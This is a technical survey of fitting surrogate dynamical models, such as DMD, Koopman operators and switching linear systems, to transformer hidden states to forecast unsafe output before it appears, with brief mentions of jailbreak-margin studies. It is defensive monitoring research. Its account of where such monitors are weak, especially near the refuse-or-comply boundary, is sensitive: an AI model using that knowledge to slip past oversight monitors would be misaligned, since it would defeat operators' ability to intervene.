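# Learned Surrogate Dynamics of Transformer Hidden States for Safety Prediction

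## Hidden states, surrogates and what a safety forecast must predict

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time. To produce each piece, it computes a long series of vectors called hidden states. A surrogate is a much smaller model that researchers fit to recordings of those vectors to predict how they will change. If a surrogate tracks the large model closely enough, an operator could run it ahead of the large model and learn in time to intervene that a conversation is heading towards, say, working instructions for a weapon. Only experiments can show whether any surrogate tracks a real model that closely. Most of the direct work on this question dates from 2025 and 2026 and uses small or older open models.

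### From text to hidden states

Most modern language models are decoder-only transformers. Such a model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model small enough to be a handy reference, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...* (Pakniyat, 2026) gives these sizes and a full set of equations.

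The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in GPT-2-small. Each layer makes two changes. Self-attention mixes into each position's vector some information from that position and earlier ones, never from later ones. A small neural network (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP) then reworks each position separately. Both add their result to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out a rescaling that comes before each change, the update at position $i$ is

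$$\tilde h_i = h_i + \mathrm{Attention}(h_1, \dots, h_i), \qquad h_i^{\mathrm{next}} = \tilde h_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde h_i).$$

The running total at a position is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is that token's hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

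For attention, the model computes two more vectors from each hidden state: a key, which determines how strongly later positions attend to this one, and a value, which is the content they receive. Later tokens never change the hidden states of earlier ones, so the software can store keys and values in a key-value cache, or KV cache, and reuse them. As *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes, the model usually processes the whole prompt in parallel to fill the cache, and each decoding step then processes only the newest token, using all the stored keys and values.

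### Four clocks

A trajectory is a sequence of hidden states, and four different things can play the part of time in it.

The shortest time step is one layer. A trajectory across layers is deterministic and short (12 steps in GPT-2-small), and each step has its own weights. When the time step is one token, every step uses the same weights, but sampling the tokens adds randomness. Pakniyat criticizes control-theoretic writing on language models for routinely conflating these two kinds of step, though they belong to different mathematical spaces, and adds an irregular time step for AI agents, which occurs whenever the model calls an outside tool.

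In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) record the final-layer vector at the end of each sentence of a model's written reasoning, on the grounds that steps between tokens are mostly small and syntactic while steps between sentences are far larger. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a longer step, the dialogue turn. It averages the hidden states over each reply and follows that average through conversations of up to 15 turns.

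The choice of clock limits how much warning a surrogate can give. A layer trajectory ends when the model emits one token, so even a perfect surrogate that starts halfway through the layers predicts less than one token ahead, unless its safety score is itself a prediction about later text. Such a surrogate may be very useful for understanding or steering a model, but longer warning has to come from the slower clocks.

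### What a complete state contains

A state is complete when it and any new input determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. A surrogate built on an incomplete state must estimate the missing information.

When each layer counts as one time step, the complete state is the set of hidden states at every position. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. They ran two prompts through the small model SmolLM2-135M, one asking for the capital of Australia and one asking what language people speak in France. They then replaced the second run's hidden states at a single layer with the first run's and let the model finish. Whichever of the 30 layers they chose, the model output "Canberra", with exactly the same probabilities as in the first run. They got the same result at all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The architecture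 guarantees this result, so it is hardly a new finding, but it confirms that information passes from layer to layer only through these hidden states.

The hidden states after layer 20 determine the current token's probabilities, but the next decoding step needs more. A new token passes through every layer from the bottom, and in each one it attends to the keys and values of all earlier positions. The layer-20 states don't directly supply those keys and values for the 20 layers below. Pakniyat proves that the cache of keys and values across all layers, plus the newly drawn token, is enough. A fixed function of the two gives the next cache and the next token probabilities, identical to what a full rerun of the text would give. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) writes decoding in the same form. Dang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do too in *DNAlign*, a method for steering models away from harmful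 output, and they list the final-layer vector alongside the cache as part of the state. The plain text so far would also be enough, since it determines the cache, but it is awkward to feed to a small linear model.

Surrogates commonly use only the hidden state of the last token. That vector doesn't include the information from other positions that attention uses at the next layer, or the cache needed for the next token. For Gemma 3-4B, Qasim and colleagues count 5 KB for one hidden state and 136 KB of cache per token, so a thousand-token conversation has a cache of more than 100 MB.

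Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, address this explicitly by holding every other position at its values for one particular prompt and letting only the last token's vector vary. With the context frozen, the next layer's vector is a function of the current one, but the function differs for each prompt. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computes each layer's response to a small change with the last token as the only token present and no cache, which also leaves out whatever attention would have brought in from the rest of the prompt.

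*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that for almost every setting of the weights, two different prompts never produce the same last-token vector. The vector therefore identifies the entire prompt, and in principle it determines everything that follows. This helps very little in practice. The paper's algorithm for recovering a prompt needs the hidden states at all positions, and the paper leaves recovery from the last position alone to future work. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a small linear model could use the difference between two vectors, let alone that the difference survives when a surrogate discards most of the vector.

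Outside inputs affect hidden states more over longer steps, such as a sentence or a turn. Each new sentence involves a series of random draws, which Carson and Reisizadeh represent with a noise term. Between turns, the user's message seems to matter a great deal. *The Assistant Axis* concerns a direction in hidden-state space that separates a model's default helpful persona from other characters it can play. In conversations with three open models, the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in the reply's position along that direction, but only 10% of the variance in the change since the previous reply. The paper concludes that a reply's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before, although users choose their messages in light of the conversation. This makes it harder for a surrogate to forecast several turns ahead, because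 the user's future messages are not yet available.

### The parts of a surrogate and four tests of it

A surrogate for safety prediction reduces the hidden state $h_t$ to a short vector $z_t$, advances that vector by one step, and computes a safety score $s_t$ from it.

$$z_t = R(h_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = G(z_t, u_t), \qquad s_t = C(z_t)$$

The term $u_t$ is any outside input, such as a sampled token, a user's message or a deliberate intervention. Nettasinghe and Joseph's surrogate is one of the simplest. $R$ projects small deviations of the last token's vector onto 32 directions, one of which tracks a concept such as toxicity. $G$ is one matrix per layer, and $C$ measures movement along the concept direction at the final layer. Other surrogates fit a single matrix to all steps or switch between several.

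The reduction $R$ can do damage that doesn't show up in ordinary statistics. Qasim and colleagues cut the key and value projections of two small models to half their rank. This kept more than 95% of the "spectral energy", roughly the squared size of the matrices, but at most 15% of the generated tokens still matched the original output. They compressed weights rather than hidden states, so the case is only an analogy, but it is a reason to be wary of a reduction justified mainly by the share of variance it keeps.

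The readout $C$ scores every hidden state, so the states with unsafe scores form a region. As with any dynamical system, we can then ask whether trajectories enter that region, whether they stay there, and what pushes them out. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) formalises this idea for hidden states. It trains a function $b$ on labelled responses, defines the safe set as all $h$ with $b(h) \ge 0$, and nudges the model's hidden state back towards that set during generation. It models the dynamics as the difference between the last two hidden states, and states that this describes only local movement and does not predict the full future trajectory.

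The easiest way to test whether a surrogate is faithful is one-step prediction. The surrogate predicts the next state from a true state, the error is recorded, and the next prediction starts from the true next state rather than the predicted one. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, tested a linear surrogate this way across the layers of Qwen2.5-3B, on exam questions from five subjects. The average error was 0.190 times the length of the true vector.

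Each layer only adds an update to the existing hidden state, so where the updates are small, a model that predicts no change will also do well. This identity baseline had an error of 0.245 on the same data. The surrogate reduced that error by about 22%, which is a real gain but a much more modest one than the raw figure suggests. Variance explained makes the result look even better. Kayal and Dashti compute it as one minus the squared relative error, so the baseline itself would score 94% if its error were a uniform 0.245. A surrogate's accuracy across layers therefore means little without the identity baseline for comparison.

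Rollout is harder because the surrogate starts from one true state and then takes its own predictions as input, as it would have to in a real forecast, so its errors can compound. In *KOALA* (2026), which forecasts human poses from WiFi signals, the relative error of a linear rollout grew from 0.08 at a tenth of a second to over 7,000 at two seconds.

A surrogate can also fit recorded trajectories but wrongly predict the effect of changing a hidden state. Nettasinghe and Joseph test for this by adding a small vector to the hidden state before a chosen layer of the real transformer and measuring how much the final concept score changes. They repeat this for every layer and compare the resulting curve with the one the surrogate predicts. This test matters most to people who want to intervene on the model or are worried about attackers doing so.

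The remaining test is whether the surrogate's predicted state gets the same safety score as the true state. The overall prediction error is not enough to determine this. Suppose a hidden state has norm 100, and its component along the direction that separates safe from unsafe varies between −2 and 2. A prediction with 19% error is off by 19 units. The safety score doesn't change if that error is orthogonal to the safety direction, but it can flip if even a fifth of the error, 3.8 units, lies along it.

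### Forecasts and classifications

A safety forecast predicts unsafe behaviour before it appears in the output. Plenty of work that uses dynamical methods and the word "prediction" does not forecast in this sense. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026), for example, fits linear dynamics to prompts and responses and uses them to classify generated text as safe or unsafe. Such a filter can keep an unsafe answer from reaching the user, but it gives no warning while the model is still writing.

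By contrast, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tracks the margin between refusing and complying in a model's next-token scores as the model responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Across 720 cases, the margins for successful and failed jailbreaks already differed by more than one standard deviation within the first five generated tokens. This difference provides a forecast, but a rough one. If both groups were normally distributed and exactly one standard deviation apart, the best single cut-off would still misclassify about 31% of cases.

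*The Assistant Axis* reports a forecast across turns. In its experiment, a model played one of 275 roles while answering an innocuous question, then received a harmful request in the next turn. The model's position along the axis in the first turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the second. Neither this forecast nor the previous one uses a model of the dynamics. Tran and colleagues' classifier is nearly a forecast too, since they label every token of an unsafe response "unsafe", including tokens that come before anything objectionable. A surrogate is worth building only if it predicts better than simple scores like these.

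Because the software samples tokens at random, a forecast over any timescale longer than a single layer's computation must predict a probability. The same prompt can lead to a refusal on one run and a full answer on the next, and even a perfect copy of the model could only give the odds. A usable forecast must also specify the event, how far ahead it looks and the alarm threshold. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), which covers risk that builds up over a conversation, scores detectors by how long they take to raise the alarm at a set threshold. This measure is closer to what an operator needs than accuracy on finished transcripts.

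An obvious alternative to using a surrogate is to let the real model write several continuations in advance and check them. This involves no approximation, but it takes as much computation as generating the text several times over. A surrogate could need far less. Advancing 32 coordinates by one linear step takes about a thousand multiplications, whereas a single layer of GPT-2-small applies about seven million weights to every token. Nettasinghe and Joseph's surrogate doesn't offer this saving as it stands, because they have to identify it afresh for each prompt by repeatedly perturbing the real layers. With a small linear rule, mathematicians can also use a limit on the error at each step to derive a limit on the error after ten steps.

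## How surrogates are fitted to recorded trajectories

Fitting a surrogate to a language model is much like system identification, the engineering practice of modelling a machine from recordings of its behaviour. Researchers first choose the state, which for a transformer means choosing the layer, the token positions and what counts as a time step. Then they record trajectories, which need to vary. If every recording comes from ordinary questions about cooking, the data don't show how hidden states move during a jailbreak, and any prediction about jailbreaks is extrapolation.

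The next choice is the model order, meaning the number of coordinates the surrogate keeps or the number of separate linear rules it can switch between. People usually compare several orders, because a surrogate misses real structure if the order is too low and fits chance patterns in the sample if it is too high. They then fit the surrogate and test it on trajectories that the fit didn't use. Successive hidden states within one reply can be very similar, so splitting the individual steps at random makes the test too easy. Splitting by whole conversation is safer, and a test of early warning should probably also hold out whole types of attack.

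### Dynamic mode decomposition

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) is one of the simplest ways to fit a surrogate when the state is a long vector. Peter Schmid developed it in fluid mechanics to extract coherent patterns from recordings of flows. *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* (Brunton, Budišić and colleagues, 2021) describes the algorithm and its history.

Put the recorded hidden states side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$. In a second matrix $Y$, put the state that came one step after each of them. The pairs can come from many different trajectories. DMD looks for the matrix $A$ that best turns $X$ into $Y$:

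$$A = \arg\min_A \|Y - AX\|_F = YX^{\dagger}.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $X^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the least-squares solution.

For a language model, this matrix is large relative to the data used to fit it. Kayal and Dashti used hidden states of 2,048 numbers, so $A$ has about 4.2 million entries. For each exam subject, they ran 100 questions through 36 layers, which gives 3,600 pairs. Each row of $A$ therefore has 2,048 unknowns and only 3,600 equations to determine them.

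DMD avoids this with a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in hidden-state space and ranks them by how much of the recorded data lies along each. The algorithm keeps the top $r$ directions (100 in Kayal and Dashti's case) and does everything else inside them:

$$X \approx U_r\Sigma_rV_r^{*}, \qquad \tilde A = U_r^{*}\,Y V_r\Sigma_r^{-1}, \qquad \tilde A W = W\Lambda, \qquad \Phi = YV_r\Sigma_r^{-1}W.$$

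The columns of $U_r$ are the directions kept, and $\tilde A$ is an $r \times r$ matrix that advances the reduced state by one step. In the notation of the previous section, multiplying by $U_r^{*}$ is the reduction $R$ and multiplying by $\tilde A$ is the rule $G$. The diagonal of $\Lambda$ holds the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of $\tilde A$, and the columns $\phi_j$ of $\Phi$ are the DMD modes, which are patterns in the full hidden state. A forecast $k$ steps ahead is a sum of these patterns, each scaled by a power of its eigenvalue:

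$$h_k \approx \sum_{j=1}^{r} \phi_j\,\lambda_j^{k}\,b_j, \qquad b = \Phi^{\dagger}h_0.$$

A mode with eigenvalue 0.9 shrinks to 35% of its size after ten steps, while one with eigenvalue 1.1 grows to 2.6 times its size. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and produce oscillations. Forecasting several steps ahead raises the eigenvalues to powers, so a small error in one of them can have little effect on the forecast at one step but a large effect at twenty.

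Because the ranking isn't based on safety, the truncation may discard a safety direction that carries little of the variation, unless the modeller adds it by hand, as Nettasinghe and Joseph do. Brunton and colleagues report that noisy measurements bias the eigenvalues, and that collecting more data doesn't remove the bias. One remedy is to fit the dynamics forwards and backwards in time and average the two.

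### The Koopman operator

DMD fits a linear model to a transformer's nonlinear dynamics. The usual justification goes back to a 1931 paper by Bernard Koopman on classical mechanics. Koopman tracked functions of the state instead of the state itself.

Let $F$ be the rule that advances the state by one step, and let $g$ be any function that turns a state into a number, such as one coordinate of a hidden state or a safety score. The Koopman operator $\mathcal K$ turns $g$ into a new function:

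$$(\mathcal K g)(x) = g(F(x)).$$

The value of $\mathcal Kg$ at $x$ is the value $g$ will have one step later. This operator is linear however twisted $F$ may be. Take any two functions $g_1$ and $g_2$ and any two numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$\mathcal K(\alpha g_1+\beta g_2)(x) = \alpha\, g_1(F(x)) + \beta\, g_2(F(x)) = \alpha(\mathcal K g_1)(x) + \beta(\mathcal K g_2)(x).$$

The derivation never needs $F(x+y)$ to equal $F(x)+F(y)$, because $F$ appears only inside the brackets. The drawback is that $\mathcal K$ acts on a space of functions, which has infinitely many dimensions. In 2009 Clarence Rowley and colleagues connected this theory to DMD, which they interpreted as approximating $\mathcal K$ using only the coordinates of the state as functions.

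For safety prediction, the natural choice of $g$ is the readout $C$. Applying $\mathcal K$ to it $n$ times gives the safety score $n$ steps from now as a function of the present state. The method also works when tokens are sampled randomly. *A Data-Driven Approximation of the Koopman Operator* (Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley, 2014) shows that when the data come from a random process with a complete state, the same kind of regression approximates the expected value of $g$ at the next step. If $g$ equals 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others, that expected value is the probability that the next state is unsafe. A classifier trained directly on what happened $n$ steps later can estimate the probability $n$ steps ahead without modeling the dynamics, so a surrogate is only worth using if it is more accurate or has another advantage, such as giving forecasts at many horizons from a single fit.

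The theory assumes that the same $F$ applies at every step. This holds from token to token if the state is complete, but not from layer to layer, because each layer has its own weights. When Kayal and Dashti fit a single matrix to all layer transitions, they average over 36 different rules as well as over prompts. The result may still be a useful summary, but it doesn't approximate the Koopman operator of any single rule.

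### A worked example

A system with two coordinates is enough to show the benefit of adding functions. Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2016), in *Koopman Invariant Subspaces and Finite Linear Representations of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, study a family of systems of this type in continuous time. Here is a version in discrete steps:

$$x_1 \to 0.9\,x_1, \qquad x_2 \to 0.5\,x_2 + 0.3\,x_1^2.$$

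The squared term makes the system nonlinear. Now treat $x_1^2$ as a third coordinate, $x_3$. Since $x_1$ becomes $0.9x_1$, its square becomes $0.81x_1^2$, so $x_3$ becomes $0.81x_3$. All three coordinates now follow a linear rule, with no approximation:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1\\ x_2\\ x_3\end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.3\\ 0 & 0 & 0.81\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x_1\\ x_2\\ x_3\end{pmatrix}.$$

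The matrix has only zeros below its diagonal, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. A function that $\mathcal K$ only multiplies by a number is called an eigenfunction, and that number is its eigenvalue. The product of two eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction, and its eigenvalue is the product of theirs. Squaring the eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.9 therefore gives one with eigenvalue $0.9^2 = 0.81$.

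If the system starts at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, then $x_3 = 1$, and one step gives $(0.9,\ 0.3,\ 0.81)$. In the second step, $x_2$ becomes $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.81 = 0.393$, so the state is $(0.81,\ 0.393,\ 0.6561)$. The original nonlinear rule gives the same values of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The eigenvalues also give a formula for any number of steps $t$ from this start, $x_2 = \tfrac{30}{31}(0.81^t - 0.5^t)$, which rises until the third step and then decays toward zero.

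A fit on $x_1$ and $x_2$ alone can go wrong in ways that depend on the data. Suppose the recordings start from many points, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ independent and spread symmetrically around zero. Then $x_1^2$ has no correlation with $x_1$ or $x_2$, so the least-squares fit doesn't capture it and gives $x_1 \to 0.9x_1$, $x_2 \to 0.5x_2$. Starting from $(1, 0)$, this fit predicts that $x_2$ stays at zero.

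Suppose instead that the only data are the two steps above. Two pairs are just enough to determine the matrix, and least squares gives $x_2 \to 0.3x_1 + 0.41x_2$. This fits both steps exactly but predicts the wrong sign for $x_2$ when started from $(-1, 0)$.

| Start | Step | True $x_2$, and three-coordinate model | Two-coordinate fit, many starts | Two-coordinate fit, one trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
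| $(1,0)$ | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| $(1,0)$ | 2 | 0.393 | 0 | 0.393 |
| $(-1,0)$ | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| $(-1,0)$ | 2 | 0.393 | 0 | −0.393 |

The same thing can happen with hidden states. If each state has 2,048 coordinates and there are fewer than 2,048 recorded pairs, an untruncated linear fit will usually reproduce its training data exactly, whatever the real dynamics are.

### When no finite set of functions closes

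The example works because the next value of $x_1^2$ is a multiple of $x_1^2$, so no further functions need to be added. In general, a set of functions spans a Koopman-invariant subspace when the next value of each function is a linear combination of the functions in the set.

Many systems have no finite set of this kind that includes the state. Consider a single coordinate with the rule $x \to 0.9x + 0.1x^2$. Adding $x^2$ as a coordinate doesn't help, because its next value is

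$$(0.9x + 0.1x^2)^2 = 0.81x^2 + 0.18x^3 + 0.01x^4.$$

That requires $x^3$ and $x^4$, and the next value of $x^4$ contains $x^8$. The highest power doubles each time, so no finite list of powers is complete.

More sophisticated functions don't solve the problem as long as they are continuous. This system has two fixed points, at 0 and at 1. Every trajectory that starts between them converges to 0, while one that starts at 1 stays there. In a finite linear system, the end point of a convergent trajectory depends continuously on its starting point. Because starting points arbitrarily close to 1 lead to 0, a finite linear model would have to send 1 to 0 as well, which it can do only if its coordinates have the same values at both points.

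Brunton and colleagues (2016) claim that no finite linear model containing the state exists for any system with several fixed points. The argument above is narrower, because it needs starting points arbitrarily close together whose trajectories end in different places. But it covers the case that matters most for safety. If a model's hidden states settle near one point when it refuses a request and near another when it complies, with a boundary between the two sets of starting states, then no finite set of continuous functions can both close on itself and contain a score that differs between the two end points. A finite linear surrogate that includes a refusal score can therefore only be approximate, and I expect it to be least accurate near the boundary, where a warning is most useful.

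Exact linear forms are even rarer for systems with outside inputs. A system without inputs always has an exact linear form in infinitely many dimensions, and finite fits approximate it, though adding functions doesn't reduce the error steadily. *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems* (Shang, Haseli and colleagues, 2026) proves that with inputs, even the infinite form exists only for systems with a special structure. The input must affect all future states linearly, and all the nonlinearity must be in a part of the system that the input never reaches.

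In the worked example, the three-coordinate model stays exactly linear if an input $u$ is added to the rule for $x_2$, but not if it is added to the rule for $x_1$, because the next value of $x_1^2$ then becomes $0.81x_1^2 + 1.8x_1u + u^2$, which includes a product of the state and the input. A sampled token passes through every nonlinear layer of a transformer, so there is little reason to expect the structure that keeps the model linear. A surrogate of the form $z_{t+1} = Az_t + Bu_t$ is easy to fit with the same least squares as DMD, but for a language model it is almost certainly an approximation.

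### Choosing the functions

Exact closure is rare, so in practice the modeller looks for functions that leave the smallest error. In Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley's extended DMD (EDMD), the modeller supplies a list of functions $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_K$, called a dictionary. The algorithm evaluates these functions on every recorded state and its successor, then uses least squares to fit a matrix that maps the first set of values to the second. If the dictionary doesn't close, no matrix can predict all the next values exactly, and the fit minimizes the squared error on the recorded data. EDMD reduces to DMD when the dictionary contains only the plain coordinates. If the dictionary is $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1^2$ and the data are varied enough, EDMD recovers the three-coordinate matrix above.

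Williams and colleagues suggest polynomials, bump-shaped functions centred on clusters of data, and polynomials defined on small boxes, but leave the best choice as an open question. For hidden states, the number of functions is a serious obstacle. The 768 coordinates of a GPT-2-small hidden state give 296,065 polynomial terms of degree two or less, and a matrix mapping these terms to one another would have almost 90 billion entries.

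Kernel DMD avoids this problem by never computing the dictionary functions explicitly. A kernel is a formula that takes two states and returns the inner product of their dictionary values. For states with two coordinates, $(1 + x\cdot z)^2$ gives the inner product for a dictionary of six functions, which covers every term up to degree two. *A Kernel-Based Method for Data-Driven Koopman Spectral Analysis* (Williams, Rowley and Kevrekidis, 2014) uses the twentieth power on a system with 256 coordinates, where an explicit dictionary would need about $10^{30}$ functions. The size of the matrix in this method depends on the number of recorded pairs, not the number of functions.

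This saves less computation in a monitor that runs live, because a kernel model must compare each new state with every stored one. With 3,600 stored states of 2,048 numbers each, that takes over seven million multiplications, about as many as one layer of GPT-2-small needs for a token. A richer set of functions also doesn't guarantee a better fit. None of the ten Gaussian-kernel settings that Kayal and Dashti tried on Qwen2.5-3B matched plain DMD.

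Past states can also serve as the extra functions. Take a signal that oscillates as $\sin(\omega k)$. No rule of the form "multiply the current value by a constant" can follow it, but two consecutive values determine the next one exactly:

$$\sin(\omega(k+1)) = 2\cos(\omega)\sin(\omega k) - \sin(\omega(k-1)).$$

Such delay coordinates are appealing for language models because earlier states may supply some of what the last token's hidden state lacks. Aswani, Jabari and Shafique (2024), in *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory*, tried them on a small network that recognises handwritten digits with 97.2% accuracy. They replaced its first hidden layer with a DMD model fitted to 500 trajectories. Accuracy was 63.5% with a delay setting of 1 and 90.2% with 10. To get trajectories long enough to fit, they had inserted ten extra trained layers before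 the replaced layer. The DMD model takes its history from those layers, so it replaces only the last step of a longer nonlinear computation.

A Koopman autoencoder learns the functions from data. It consists of an encoder network $E$ that turns the hidden state into a new vector, a matrix $K$ that advances this vector by one step, and a decoder network $D$ that turns it back into a hidden state. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

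$$\underbrace{\|h_t - D(E(h_t))\|^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \alpha\underbrace{\|h_{t+1} - D(KE(h_t))\|^2}_{\text{prediction}} + \beta\underbrace{\|E(h_{t+1}) - KE(h_t)\|^2}_{\text{linearity}}.$$

The reconstruction loss makes the encoder keep enough information to recover the hidden state. The prediction loss penalises errors in the predicted next hidden state, and the linearity loss penalises differences between the encoded next state and the matrix's prediction of it. The linearity loss alone can be reduced to zero by a useless encoder that maps every state to zero. Modellers often extend the linearity loss over several steps, comparing $E(h_{t+p})$ with $K^pE(h_t)$, so that training penalises rollout errors as well as one-step errors.

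Miller, O'Neill and colleagues (2022), in *Eigenvalue Initialisation and Regularisation for Koopman Autoencoders*, add ways to control the eigenvalues of $K$, because eigenvalues with magnitude above one make long rollouts explode. They start training from matrices whose eigenvalues have magnitude at most one, and in some runs also penalise eigenvalues whose magnitude differs from one. On sea-surface temperatures, the better starting matrix cut the cumulative test error from 3.12 to 1.02. On a simulated pendulum, an existing method without either change did best. Aswani and Jabari (2026), in *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics*, use an autoencoder as a surrogate for the layers of small classifiers, and edit its linear dynamics to make a classifier forget a chosen class.

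Some designs fall between EDMD and a full autoencoder. *ReLaX* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) learns a dictionary, made of one linear layer and a squashing function, from the last-layer hidden states of language models that write out their reasoning. It uses the resulting eigenvalues to encourage variety during training and does not forecast with them.

All these methods can produce eigenvalues that the real system doesn't have. The one-trajectory fit in the worked example has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.41, and the second is spurious. *Data-driven discovery of Koopman eigenfunctions for control* (2017) recommends checking eigenfunctions first and building the model only from those that pass.

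The function is easy to check on new trajectories because its value should be multiplied by its eigenvalue at each step. The function with eigenvalue 0.41 is roughly $x_2 - 0.61x_1$. From the new starting point $(-1, 0)$, its value should fall to 41% of its initial value in one step, but it grows by 39%.

### One input or the average of many

Another way to get a linear model is to differentiate the network. The Jacobian $J(h)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$ at one particular state $h$, and it gives the effect of a small change $\delta$:

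$$F(h+\delta) \approx F(h) + J(h)\,\delta.$$

It needs no recorded trajectories, but it describes only the neighbourhood of a single state and changes from input to input. Kayal and Dashti contrast it with DMD, which finds the single matrix that best fits all the prompts and layers in the data together. They chose DMD because they wanted to describe how a model handles a whole topic.

The Jacobian and the fitted matrix can predict very different effects for the same intervention. In the worked example, the Jacobian's entry for the effect of $x_1$ on $x_2$ is $0.6x_1$. At $(1,0)$ it predicts that raising $x_1$ by 0.1 will raise the next $x_2$ by 0.06, and the actual increase is 0.063. The two-coordinate fit to many starts predicts no effect, because the positive effects where $x_1 > 0$ cancel the negative effects where $x_1 < 0$. Both matrices have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, so comparing eigenvalues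 wouldn't reveal the difference.

The Jacobian is also inaccurate far from the point where it was computed. Extrapolated from $(1,0)$ to $(-1,0)$, it predicts a next $x_2$ of −0.9, but the true value is 0.3. A local fit, such as the one Nettasinghe and Joseph obtain by perturbing each layer, is therefore better suited to steering a model on one known prompt. A monitor for unseen conversations can't rely on a fit to one prompt, and recomputing the fit for each new state requires running the large model again.

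### Switching linear systems

A switching linear system is a compromise between one matrix for everything and a new matrix for every state. It has a small number of linear rules and a hidden label $s_t$, the regime, that determines which rule applies at each step:

$$z_{t+1} = A_{s_t}z_t + b_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \Pr(s_{t+1}=j \mid s_t=i) = P_{ij}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise and $P$ is a table of the probabilities of moving from one regime to another. Two regimes can approximate $x \to 0.9x + 0.1x^2$ fairly well. Near 0 the rule is close to $x \to 0.9x$, and near 1 the distance from 1 grows by a factor of about 1.1 per step. The regimes have separate fixed points, at 0 and 1, which a single linear rule could not provide. Carson and Reisizadeh fit a model of this kind to hidden states recorded sentence by sentence.

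If the regimes were known, fitting would be a separate least-squares problem for each one. If the rules were known, it would be easy to work out which regime probably produced each step. Expectation-maximization handles the case where both are unknown by alternating between the two problems, starting from a guess:

1. In the expectation step, the algorithm holds the rules fixed and computes $\gamma_t(k)$, the probability that regime $k$ was active at step $t$. It passes forwards and backwards along each trajectory, combining how well each rule predicts each step with how likely the switches are.
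2. In the maximization step, it refits each rule with those probabilities as weights, choosing $A_k$ and $b_k$ to minimise $\sum_t \gamma_t(k)\,\|z_{t+1} - A_kz_t - b_k\|^2$. It also updates the noise levels and the table $P$.

Each round of expectation-maximization makes the recorded data at least as probable under the model as before, but the procedure can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, so people run it from several starting guesses. They choose the number of regimes by how well the model predicts held-out trajectories. If $z_t$ is observed only through noisy measurements, the exact expectation step has to consider every possible sequence of regimes, so in practice modellers approximate it.

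The fit groups steps into regimes by the linear rule they share. It does not establish that any regime is "unsafe", so that label needs separate evidence.

Forecasting with a switching model also takes more care than fitting one. The backward pass infers earlier regimes from later steps, which a live monitor doesn't have, so a fair test of early warning has to use regime probabilities computed from the past alone. Future regimes are also unknown. Four regimes allow about a million possible sequences over ten steps, so a forecaster typically samples some of them and averages the results.

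In the basic model, the probability of a switch also does not depend on the state. A two-regime surrogate for $x \to 0.9x + 0.1x^2$ would switch between its rules at random, even when $x$ was close to 0. Letting the switching probabilities depend on $z_t$ fixes this, but adds parameters that must be estimated from the same recordings.

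## What error bounds can and cannot guarantee

A short derivation limits how far a surrogate's one-step errors can add up in a rollout.

### From one step to many

Let $z_t$ be the true reduced state at step $t$ and $\hat z_t$ the forecast from the surrogate $G$, with both starting from the same point. The derivation uses two numbers. The first is the largest one-step error $e$, the maximum distance between $z_{t+1}$ and $G(z_t)$ along the true trajectory. The second is the surrogate's Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which applying $G$ can stretch the distance between two states. If $G$ is a matrix, $L$ is its largest singular value (its spectral norm).

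Write $E_t = \|z_t - \hat z_t\|$ for the rollout error. Going from the true next state to the forecast by way of $G(z_t)$ gives

$$E_{t+1} \le \|z_{t+1} - G(z_t)\| + \|G(z_t) - G(\hat z_t)\| \le e + L\,E_t.$$

Each step stretches the existing error by at most $L$ and adds at most $e$. Starting from zero error, this gives

$$E_n \le e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{n-1}) = e\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1},$$

or simply $ne$ when $L = 1$.

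With $e = 0.01$ and 36 steps, one for each layer of Qwen2.5-3B, the bound is about 0.10 for $L = 0.9$, 0.36 for $L = 1$ and 2.99 for $L = 1.1$. When $L$ is below 1, the bound never exceeds $e/(1-L)$, however long the forecast is. Chen and Deng (2026) write in *Flow Marching for a Generative PDE Foundation Model* that when simulators are trained on one-step error, their one-step bias grows exponentially during rollouts. The bound here grows exponentially only when $L$ is above 1.

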